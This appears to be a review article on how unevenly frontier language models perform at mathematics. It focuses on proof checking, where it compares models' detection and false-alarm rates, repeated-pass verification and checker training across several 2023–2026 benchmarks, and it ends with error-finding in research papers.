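# Uneven mathematical abilities in frontier language models: checking arguments, calculating, modelling and carrying out strategies

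## What an uneven mathematical profile is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs. These general-purpose programs also do mathematics, from school exercises to research problems, but their ability is uneven. A model may do one task very well and fail at another that most people would expect it to handle too. People often describe language models as strong at finding flaws in arguments they are given, and weak at long calculations, turning real situations into mathematics, and carrying a strategy through.

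The summary involves four skills:

- Checking an argument: judging whether it is correct and, if not, where it first goes wrong. For example, find the first false step, if there is one, in a page-long proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.
- Symbolic computation: exact manipulation of numbers and formulas. For example, work out the determinant of an 8-by-8 matrix of whole numbers.
- Mathematical modelling: turning a real situation into assumptions, variables and equations, solving them, and testing the answer against the situation. For example, decide how many checkouts a supermarket should open on a Saturday morning.
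- Applying a solution strategy: carrying out a known method without slips. For example, prove by induction that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

Parts of the summary date from ChatGPT's first year. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) reported that models were helpful but unreliable at finding mistakes in proofs, and that they struggled with arithmetic on large numbers. *Evaluation of LLMs for mathematical problem solving* (2025) still called them weak in symbolic computation and multi-step algorithms, but by then there was already contrary evidence. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) examined models' answers to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that the algebra and arithmetic in their failed proofs were generally strong, though done without outside software. The models almost always presented those proofs as complete. This counts against them as critics, although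 judging one's own proof and judging someone else's may well be different tasks.

### How a language model works on a problem

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits, so a seven-digit number can be split into three tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of about 120 studies, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) see a mismatch between this procedure and mathematics, because training favours a plausible next token, whereas a derivation has to be valid from beginning to end. In their example, a word problem about two girls planting flowers, the model sets up *x* + 10 = 20, finds *x* = 10, divides by two to get 5 flowers each, and then writes "Final Answer: 6".

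The working in that example is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The model can use these steps as scratch paper because it predicts each new token from all the text so far, including what it has written itself. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which it can try an approach, find a fault in it and start over.

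In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter, a mathematics professor, describes an exercise that separates the two kinds of model. Vatter asks first-year students to show that any *n* + 1 integers chosen from 1 to 2*n* + 1 include two with no common divisor except 1. Neighbouring integers share no divisor except 1, so a natural first step is to sort the numbers into pairs, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on up to {2*n* − 1, 2*n*}, with 2*n* + 1 left over. If the selection contains both members of a pair, the proof is done. But there are *n* + 1 groups, counting the leftover, and *n* + 1 chosen numbers, so the selection might take exactly one number from each group. ChatGPT-5-Instant, a quick version that answers without long working, usually got this far and then either forgot the leftover or asserted that an odd number shares no divisor with any even number, which is false because 9 and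 6 share 3. In dozens of tries Vatter never saw it finish correctly. The remaining case takes one line to prove, because the selection then contains 2*n* + 1 together with 1 or 2, and neither 1 nor 2 shares a divisor with an odd number, except 1.

The reasoning version did better. It began with the same faulty proof, identified the fault, failed to fix it, and then usually reached a correct proof by another approach within a couple of minutes. The quick version could not finish this first-year exercise, yet it correctly outlined why half of all primes have the form *x*² + 3*y*², a question that takes a student years of coursework to approach.

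Tool use changes the task again, because the model writes a short program or a command for a computer algebra system, and other software runs it and returns the result as text. Exact software does not make slips such as dropping a digit halfway through a determinant, so a calculation score means little unless we know whether the model had tools.

### Why one score is not enough

In 2002, a report from the Danish KOM project (Competencies and the Learning of Mathematics) divided mathematical competence into eight overlapping parts. Its framework has since had a wide influence on mathematics education. Four of the parts correspond roughly to the four skills above: reasoning, modelling, problem handling, and the handling of symbols and formal rules. Reasoning is the ability to justify mathematical claims and assess other people's justifications. Modelling applies mathematics to situations outside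 it. Problem handling includes devising and carrying out strategies for questions already in mathematical form. The original report did not clearly separate problem handling from modelling, but a later revision limited problem handling to problems within mathematics.

The correspondence is weakest for reasoning, where KOM puts making an argument and criticising one under a single heading, which has to be split for language models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranked eleven model configurations on both tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 came second at writing undergraduate-level proofs but ninth at checking proofs.

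People are uneven too, as Vatter grants, but in a predictable way. A student who can handle advanced material rarely makes mistakes in elementary logic, because learning the advanced material requires absorbing the logic first. An examiner can therefore infer a good deal about a student from one mark, but the same inference is much riskier with a model.

Even a perfect score on final answers doesn't show whether a model can find different solutions or whether its working is sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models, which were among the most capable of their date, on 80 problems from American school competitions. Every model got between 95% and 100% of the answers right when prompted for one solution. When prompted for several different solutions, the models found substantially fewer approaches than a human reference set contained, though between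 them they also found 50 valid ones that the set lacked. For *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators checked model solutions that had reached the correct final answer and found a wrong step in 3.5% of them on the easiest set of problems and in 51.8% on the hardest.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate ability profiles from ordinary test results. They recorded which questions 41 models got right on three standard mathematics tests, and used a table showing which of 35 abilities each question required. They then fitted a statistical model, in which higher ability can only raise the chance of a correct answer, to find the ability levels that best explained the results. The profiles predicted answers to questions left out of the fitting fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.80 to 0.89 within a test and 0.77 to 0.86 from one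 test to another. Estimates were unstable for abilities tested by fewer than ten questions.

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) used a related approach and found an uneven profile for DeepSeek. Its estimated probability of having mastered a skill was 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vector operations. The estimates for the Qwen models varied much less across skills.

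These methods can only detect abilities that the questions test. The list that Zhang and colleagues used includes critical reasoning and multi-step problem solving, but their three tests consist of questions with short answers. Fitting those results cannot show whether a model can find the gap in a two-page proof. Testing that ability requires giving the model a proof to check.

### GHOSTS, an early set of separate tests

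Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) set separate tasks in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*. Their collection, GHOSTS, has 709 questions in six parts: graduate textbook exercises, holes in proofs, olympiad problems, symbolic integration, a sample of school competition problems, and fact-finding questions such as naming an object from its description. Two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 answered all of them, and GPT-4 answered a subset of 170. The models worked in text alone, with no follow-up questions.

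Frieder and colleagues had mathematicians on their team rate each answer from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the answer missed the question, a 2 that it showed an understanding of the question but was entirely wrong, and a 5 that it was completely correct. They set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5.

| Task | ChatGPT, 9 January 2023 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 3.93 | 4.56 |
| Graduate textbook exercises | 3.17 | 3.80 |
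| Symbolic integration | 2.51 | 3.50 |
| All questions | 3.20 | 4.15 |

Integration was a clear weakness. The earlier version of ChatGPT scored a 2 on seven in ten integrals and even integrated *x*²/2 incorrectly, giving *x*³/3 instead of *x*³/6 (plus a constant in both cases). An older program that did only this kind of symbolic work had solved nearly all of a comparable set. But the same version of ChatGPT mostly passed at filling gaps in proofs.

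For that last result, the team deleted a passage from a proof, or stopped the proof early, and asked the model to supply what was missing. None of the six parts of GHOSTS tested whether the model could tell if a finished proof was right, so the result doesn't support the idea that models make good critics. GHOSTS also had no part devoted to modelling a real situation, so it provides evidence on only half of the common summary.

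Its scores are out of date because newer models long ago replaced the ones it tested. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) already reported four new mathematical results, all modest in scope, that researchers had obtained with GPT-5's help and checked themselves. By August 2026 OpenAI had solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Even so, Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models were still not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics.

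So "weak" here means unreliable under stated conditions, not incapable. Those conditions are the model and the date, whether it has tools, and the length and kind of problem. A model may settle a famous question and still be unreliable at a much more modest task.

### Scoring a checker

Marking a calculation is simple because it has a right answer, but a fair score for a proof checker must count both the flaws it misses and the sound proofs it objects to. The detection rate *D* is the share of flawed proofs that the checker judges flawed. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct proofs that it judges flawed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) sets out other names that papers on proof checking often use. The true negative rate (TNR) is *D*, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct proofs that the checker accepts, or 1 − *F*.

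Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of those two rates. In the notation used here, the formula that Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, give for it becomes:

balanced F1 = 2 × *D* × (1 − *F*) / (*D* + 1 − *F*)

A harmonic mean can never exceed twice the smaller of its two numbers, so a checker cannot make up for a very bad rate with a very good one. Take 100 proofs, 50 of them valid and 50 flawed, and a checker that accepts everything. It is right about the 50 valid proofs and wrong about the rest, which gives it an accuracy of 50%. It has caught no flaws, so *D* is 0. It has raised no false alarms, so 1 − *F* is 1. The formula gives 2 × 0 × 1 / (0 + 1), which is zero. Here are some other imaginary checkers on the same 100 proofs:

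| Checker | Flawed proofs caught, of 50 | Valid proofs rejected, of 50 | Accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin (typical result) | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 20 | 2 | 68% | 56% |
| Even-handed | 34 | 16 | 68% | 68% |

The last two checkers have the same accuracy, but the lenient one misses 30 flawed proofs and the even-handed one misses 16. Accuracy also depends on the mix of valid and flawed proofs. With 90 valid and 10 flawed, the checker that accepts everything would reach 90% accuracy, but its balanced F1 would still be zero.

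Real models come close to this extreme. When Pandit and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to name the first wrong step in solutions to olympiad-level problems, the plain average of its two rates was 49.44%, about chance level, but its balanced F1 was 2.50%. Both figures can hold only if one rate was near 98% and the other near 1%. Since weak checkers in the study passed almost every step, the high rate was clearly the one for correct work and the low rate the one for errors.

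Balanced F1 treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, but someone who means to build on a proof will usually mind the missed flaw more. The basic version of the score also ignores the checker's reasons, so rejecting a flawed proof because of a sound step counts as a success. Kong and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version, which compares the checker's explanation and where it locates the error with what human experts found.

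## Judging whether a given proof is correct

A model that checks a proof receives a problem and a complete proof with numbered steps, and must decide whether the proof is correct. In AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues asked the model for a written assessment, a list of errors, and the number of the earliest faulty step. An empty list meant that the model judged the proof correct. They instructed the model to accept any sound method, however unusual, but to treat a claim as correct only if the proof adequately justified it.

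One example is a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve would have to bend by the same amount everywhere, which makes it a circle, and step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest. But the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same kind of reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since every other positive whole number has a larger square and so can't be the largest.

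That gap is a fatal error because the whole argument fails without the missing piece. A recoverable error is a local mistake that a small correction would fix. Step 5 of the same proof contains one. It defines a vector pointing to one side of the curve, then uses a formula meant for the other side.

Model-written proofs often contain a recoverable error before the fatal one, so recording only the first error could miss the fatal one. Kong and colleagues therefore had experts with doctoral-level training read each proof in full and record the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and the reasons for their judgments.

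### Results on 888 proofs

The test dates from July 2026 and contains 888 proofs, all written by language models. The problems come from undergraduate and doctoral examinations, textbooks and a university mathematics contest. Eleven model configurations each judged every proof four times, and each score is an average over those attempts. The published set-up includes no outside software.

The table below shows the published rates converted to detection and false-alarm rates. The two proving columns come from a companion test in which the same models wrote proofs themselves. All figures are percentages.

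| Model | Proving, undergraduate | Proving, doctoral | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 21.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 | 73.3 | 21.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 53.3 | 46.1 | 73.8 | 21.6 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 66.9 | 17.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
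| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 63.1 | 19.2 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 55.2 | 8.5 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 3.6 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 4.8 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 38.7 | 4.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

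Every model caught fewer than three-quarters of the flawed proofs, and four caught fewer than half. Those four rarely flagged any proof as flawed, and their false-alarm rates were 6% or less.

Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting) each judged 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 would reject about 4 of the valid proofs and approve about 62 of the flawed ones, so 39% of its approvals would be wrong, but fewer than one in ten of its rejections would be. GPT-5.5-xhigh would reject about 21 valid proofs and approve about 27 flawed ones, so a quarter of its approvals and a little over a fifth of its rejections would be wrong. A rejection from Claude Opus 4.8 therefore deserves more weight than one from GPT-5.5-xhigh, and an approval deserves less.

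The scores in the last column also depend on the model's reasons. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each answer with the experts' notes, and its ratings agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. A model that rejected a flawed proof got full credit only if it found all the errors that mattered. It got 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed lesser ones, and 0.5 if its reasons were mostly wrong. On this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1, at 65.1. The average across all models fell by 9 points, even though half credit for bad reasons is rather generous.

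GPT-5.5-xhigh's detection score dropped from 73.3 to 55.1 under this marking, or about 0.75 credit per flawed proof it rejected. Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped from 37.9 to 35.0, or about 0.92 credit per proof. Claude objected much less often, but its objections to flawed proofs usually matched what the experts had found.

Kong and colleagues also classified the mistakes of two of the checkers. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs in this analysis. Of these, 51 made an unjustified leap, asserting something substantial without an argument, 15 contained a miscalculation, and 14 left out a case or a key part of the derivation. The model also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about routine steps that mathematicians normally leave out. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones.

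These results look worse than results from everyday checking would, partly because of how the proofs were chosen. Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each candidate proof several times, kept those on which its verdicts varied, and discarded those that were trivial for it to judge. This removed most of the obviously right or wrong proofs, so the scores measure performance on hard cases.

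The results also depend on the definition of a flawed proof. A proof counts as flawed if the experts found any error, even a single repairable slip. In 11 of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, the missed error was a reference to the wrong earlier step in support of a true statement. Few readers would reject a proof for that. But most of its misses were more serious and included unjustified leaps, which the strict definition does not excuse.

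### Proving compared with checking

The companion test has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at doctoral level. Kong and colleagues trained a checker to mark the models' proofs against a correct solution. GPT-5.5-xhigh did best, scoring 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. Every model did worse on the doctoral problems, by 17 percentage points on average.

A model's proving score is a poor guide to its checking score. Claude Opus 4.8 proved nearly three times as many undergraduate results as gpt-oss-120b, but their verdict-only checking scores were almost identical. Raising GPT-5.5 from its high to its xhigh setting added 11 points to its undergraduate proving score but left its verdict-only checking score at 76.0.

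These comparisons use different problems for the two tasks, so Kong and colleagues also looked at 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, with 91 proofs to check. They measured how similarly the two tasks ranked the models, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order). Proving had a correlation of only 0.21 with reason-checked balanced F1 but 0.78 with detection, so the better provers tended to catch more flaws.

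The stronger provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, which cancelled out much of this advantage. The correlation between proving and accepting valid proofs was −0.49. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover on these problems, accepted only 53% of the valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main exception. It came third at proving but accepted 96% of the valid proofs and had one of the lower detection scores. The exact correlations could easily shift because they come from eleven configurations and 91 proofs, but the two opposite tendencies explain why a single checking score hardly correlates with proving ability.

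Kong and colleagues also infer that a model may avoid an error in its own work and still overlook it in someone else's. When GPT-5.5-xhigh's own proofs failed, the most common problem was a wrong start, such as trying to disprove a true statement. Faulty reasoning steps accounted for 28% of these failures but 66% of the flaws it missed when checking proofs.

That may be right, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. The proofs came from a range of models, and weaker models make more reasoning errors. Reasoning errors also made up a similar share of the misses (61%) for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker prover. The shares could therefore largely reflect which kinds of errors the proofs contained.

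### Repeated judgements and the choice of prompt

Models did better on olympiad-level proofs that had not been selected for being hard to check. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three collections of model-written proofs that humans had graded. The models saw no reference solution or marking scheme. In two of the collections, only proofs with full marks counted as correct.

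Naik and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed proofs detected and the share of valid proofs accepted. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting. On the AdvancedMathBench proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy works out to 71.5%. The harder mathematics and the deliberate choice of doubtful proofs probably both contribute to the gap.

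They also measured consistency by giving each model the same proof and prompt three times. A model was consistent on a proof if all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models trailed the frontier models by at most about 10 points in balanced accuracy but by up to 25 points in consistency. More reasoning effort made every model more consistent. A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, since a checker that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent.

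The prompt mattered even more than model size. One prompt gave minimal instructions, another called for a strict check of every step, and a third used a points scheme. Switching to the strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points, because the model rejected so many valid proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading step by step may overlook how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

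Yet the same strict prompt had helped in an earlier study. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model that accepted nearly everything under a general prompt. Only 18% of the competition proofs it accepted under the general prompt were valid. Under the strict prompt that share rose to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the valid proofs. Strict instructions can evidently improve a lenient checker but make an already strict one worse, so a prompt needs testing with the model that will use it.

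Naik and colleagues then found two common ways that checkers come to accept flawed proofs. In one, the model restates the faulty step in its own words and endorses it. In the other, it identifies a missing argument, supplies one itself, and gives the proof credit for it.

One of their remedies makes use of the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed any real repair. This prompt is one of twelve error-hunting prompts they developed with an AI coding assistant. With the twelve prompts combined, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. So the small model could recognise nearly all of these errors when a prompt directed it to the right kind of problem.

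That result is somewhat inflated. The assistant refined the prompts on those same 140 proofs. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, wrote the list of errors to be found, and the researchers inspected 15 of them. Some prompts also produced false alarms on more than a third of valid proofs.

### How human graders compare

Experts disagree about proofs too. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a highly qualified mathematician marked 600 model-written answers to university textbook exercises, mostly proofs. A second mathematician independently marked 180 of them, and the two agreed on 89.4% of the verdicts. An automatic checker built on GPT-5.6-luna agreed with the final human verdicts 85.9% of the time. Because so few answers were marked twice, the gap between these figures could be due to chance. The mathematicians and the checker all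 had a reference solution, which makes marking easier.

Even when both mathematicians rejected an answer, they named the same first faulty step only 52.8% of the time, and were within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. A test that requires a model to name one particular step therefore requires more agreement than experts reach among themselves.

Models fall further behind people when grading involves partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to produce 48 solutions, each to be graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two human graders reached 0.76 and were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference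 solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

Several models graded too generously. Given the marking scheme and a single attempt, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average, and Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too harsh. So the tendency to accept too much affects partial marks as well as verdicts, though not in every model. The sample is small and covers only six problems, all from one competition.

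Agreement with human labels can also be misleading, because some of the labels are wrong. In the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs labelled by humans, an estimated 90.4% of the labels are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b already agreed with the labels on 87.7% of the test proofs, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

They also wrote a crude rule that involved no mathematics. It rejected any proof of a problem containing the word "triangle", and accepted any other proof only if the text contained three hyphens in a row. The rule scored 65% and beat GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs tended to separate sections with hyphens. A checker can also rely on such patterns, so a good score on one collection may partly reflect them.

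When a model rejects a proof that human graders accepted, the model is sometimes right. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* includes a manual review of these apparent false alarms on olympiad proofs. Of those reviewed, 8 of 10 by Gemini 3 Pro and 9 of 20 by GPT-5 identified critical errors that the graders had missed, while 18 of 20 by the small Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense. Published false-alarm rates may therefore be too high for strong models, at least on that collection, but they seem about right for weak ones.

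### Training a model to check

Developers can train a checker by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B and about 2,000 expert-marked proofs. They then tested each stage of the training on 94 proofs that they had kept aside:

| Stage | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
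|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6 | 23.9 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 67.3 | 34.5 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the right reasons too | 72.1 | 33.9 | 69.0 |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 79.8 | 43.2 | 66.4 |
| Repaired, correct proofs added | 77.0 | 18.6 | 79.1 |

Rewarding the model for good reasons helped it catch more flaws without raising more false alarms. The choice of training proofs had a larger effect. When most of the added examples were flawed, the model learned to reject too many proofs. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which yielded about 1,200 correct examples.

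On the same 94 proofs, the general-purpose GPT-5.5-xhigh had a balanced F1 of 70.6, so a relatively small model with specialised training can outperform a frontier model. The advantage may be smaller on other benchmarks, because the trained checker had not seen these 94 proofs but was trained on other proofs of problems from the same benchmark.

Mahdavi and colleagues are more doubtful about what such training teaches. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of valid proofs among those the model accepted rose from 23% to 54%.

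They then tried the checker on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Before training, 60% of the solutions it accepted had the right answer. Afterwards 63% did, a difference within the noise. The share of right-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. A strict checker should reject some of these, since a right answer can come from bad reasoning. But if the checker had come to understand the mathematics better, a larger share of the solutions it accepted should have had right answers. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the training had mostly recalibrated the model, teaching it to penalise missing justifications and other matters of style.

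This is consistent with the results of Kong and colleagues, who rewarded reasons as well as verdicts and reduced false alarms while improving detection. But it means that a trained checker needs a test that gives no credit for strictness alone.

### Requiring several approvals

Checking the same proof several times can also catch more flaws. Pessimistic verification rejects a proof if any of these checks reports a flaw.

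Suppose a flaw is so subtle that each checking pass has only a 30% chance of catching it. A majority of eight passes would catch it about 6% of the time, but at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* gives this kind of reason for rejecting a proof if any pass objects, rather than taking a vote, and in its experiments majority voting barely helped. The drawback is that every extra pass is another chance to reject a valid proof.

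A checker that accepts a proof only if all eight passes accept it could reject most valid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates on AdvancedMathBench illustrate this, assuming its passes are independent. A flawed proof gets past one pass with probability 1 − 0.733 = 0.267 and all eight with probability 0.267⁸, or about once in 39,000. A valid proof passes once with probability 0.789 and all eight times with probability 0.789⁸, or about 0.15. The checker would catch almost every flawed proof, but it would reject 85% of valid ones, and its balanced F1 would fall from 76% to about 26%.

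Repeated passes by real checkers are far from independent. When Kong and colleagues ran eight passes of their trained checker, its detection rate rose from 77.0% to 85.0% and its false-alarm rate rose only from 18.6% to 20.6%, for a balanced F1 of 82.1. If the passes had been independent, detection would have risen to almost 100% and false alarms to 81%.

A detection rate is an average over proofs, so it doesn't determine how many flaws repeated passes will find. If every flaw had a 77% chance of discovery on each pass, eight passes would find nearly all of them. If the checker always found the same 77% of flaws and never found the rest, eight passes would find no more than a single pass. The passes use the same model, prompt and proof, and differ only in the random choice of tokens, so they tend to miss the same flaws and raise the same mistaken objections. The overlap in mistaken objections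 is why so many valid proofs are still accepted.

The votes Fang and colleagues recorded show this directly. Their checker also used eight passes, and all eight gave the same verdict on 74% of the answers. Their figures imply that the passes unanimously rejected about 60% of the flawed answers and unanimously accepted about 7%. Independent passes with a fixed chance of catching a flawed answer could not produce both results. For all eight to reject 60% of the flawed answers, each pass would need to catch about 94% of them, and then all eight would accept almost none.

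The 15% miss rate of Kong and colleagues' trained checker comes from hard cases. When the same checker marked gpt-oss-120b's attempts at the doctoral-level problems, it accepted only 2.2% of them. If it had missed 15% of the flawed proofs there too, it would have accepted at least 15% of the attempts. Most of those attempts were presumably wrong in ways that were easier to see.

Checking a research-level proof several times may find almost no more errors than checking it once. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 sixteen AI-written proofs in which mathematician referees had found 24 errors. A single pass over the whole proof found 54% of the errors, and adding more passes barely changed this figure.

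They did better by having a model first rewrite the proof as a series of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module in a separate pass. In an olympiad example, an earlier result showed only that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is wrong because the set could contain 1 and −2. The checker caught the error when the two statements appeared together in a short module.

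On the sixteen research-level proofs, this method found 66% of the errors in one pass and 71% with more passes. Under both methods, about three-quarters of the objections matched the referees', so the improvement did not come from objecting indiscriminately. But there were only 24 errors, so the initial advantage amounts to about three errors.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* varies the passes in a simpler way. The checker reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, stopping once it finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

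Combining different prompts can make a model better at judging proofs. Naik and colleagues combined twelve calls to a model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised prompts, such as one for checking that the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses. They accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%. Repeating the model's best single prompt twelve times was less accurate, even with the most favourable voting threshold.

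Their threshold of eight out of twelve also shows that a checker need not require unanimous approval. In the data from Fang and colleagues, human experts accepted 68% of answers that received exactly one objection in eight passes. On their figures, requiring all eight approvals gives a detection rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 21%. Requiring seven would lower detection to about 88% and false alarms to about 10%, and would raise the balanced F1 from about 85% to 89%.

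*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Requiring a unanimous vote made acceptances more trustworthy and verdicts more stable, while majority voting accepted more of the valid proofs. The stricter rule suits someone building on a proof, while a looser one makes more sense for sorting through many attempts, where rejecting a correct proof is also a serious loss.

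## Finding errors in research papers

Reviewing a research paper is more open-ended than grading a proof, where a model gets one argument and has to accept or reject it. A paper may run to dozens of pages and be mostly correct, and the reviewer doesn't know where to look or how many errors there are, if any.

Long papers are harder to check because models tend to get worse at a task as their input grows, an effect known as context rot. Errors are also rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber them. If 3 of a paper's 200 steps are wrong, a model that wrongly flags 2% of the sound steps will raise about four false alarms. And when nobody knows how many errors there are, it is hard to tell when the search is finished, or whether an unexpected flagged error is a false alarm.

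One way to handle a long paper is to check it in pieces. Barkallah and colleagues tested their modular method on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed. It found clearly more errors than reading each paper all at once. On competition proofs, which are much shorter, both approaches had found around 90% of the errors.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain from a program called OpenAIReview, which gives the model one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The researchers planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper in one go and 71.6% with OpenAIReview. The program helped most with errors in the prose, such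 as faulty reasoning, which often can't be spotted without information from several pages away.

These scores are far above those of earlier models. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than about 21% of them.

### Errors that authors later corrected

Authors often post a paper on arXiv, a public website for research papers, before any journal has reviewed it, and replace it when they find a mistake. Researchers can then test whether a model finds the mistake in the first version, using the correction as part of the answer key. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, uses this method in a test called MathErrataBench. The test has 200 papers, mainly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers.

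The model receives the full source text of a paper and returns a list of issues, with a location, type, severity and explanation for each. The answer key contains 717 issues, most of them taken from the authors' own corrections. An issue is a statement, a definition, or a step in a proof or algorithm that is wrong, unclear, incomplete or unsupported. Typos don't count, but an error in one symbol can count if a reader could not have worked out the right symbol from the text.

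An issue's severity depends on what it would take to repair it. A minor issue has a short, routine fix, while a moderate one needs a real argument or a somewhat weaker claim. A serious issue needs an essentially new proof, forces the paper to give up a major part of its mathematics, or has no known repair. Only 47 of the 717 issues are serious.

The next table shows how many issues of each kind there are, and what share of them the eleven tested models found on average:

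| Kind of issue | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated condition | 173 | 44% |
| Claim in the text that goes too far | 131 | 35% |
| Theorem that claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Other false statement | 35 | 32% |

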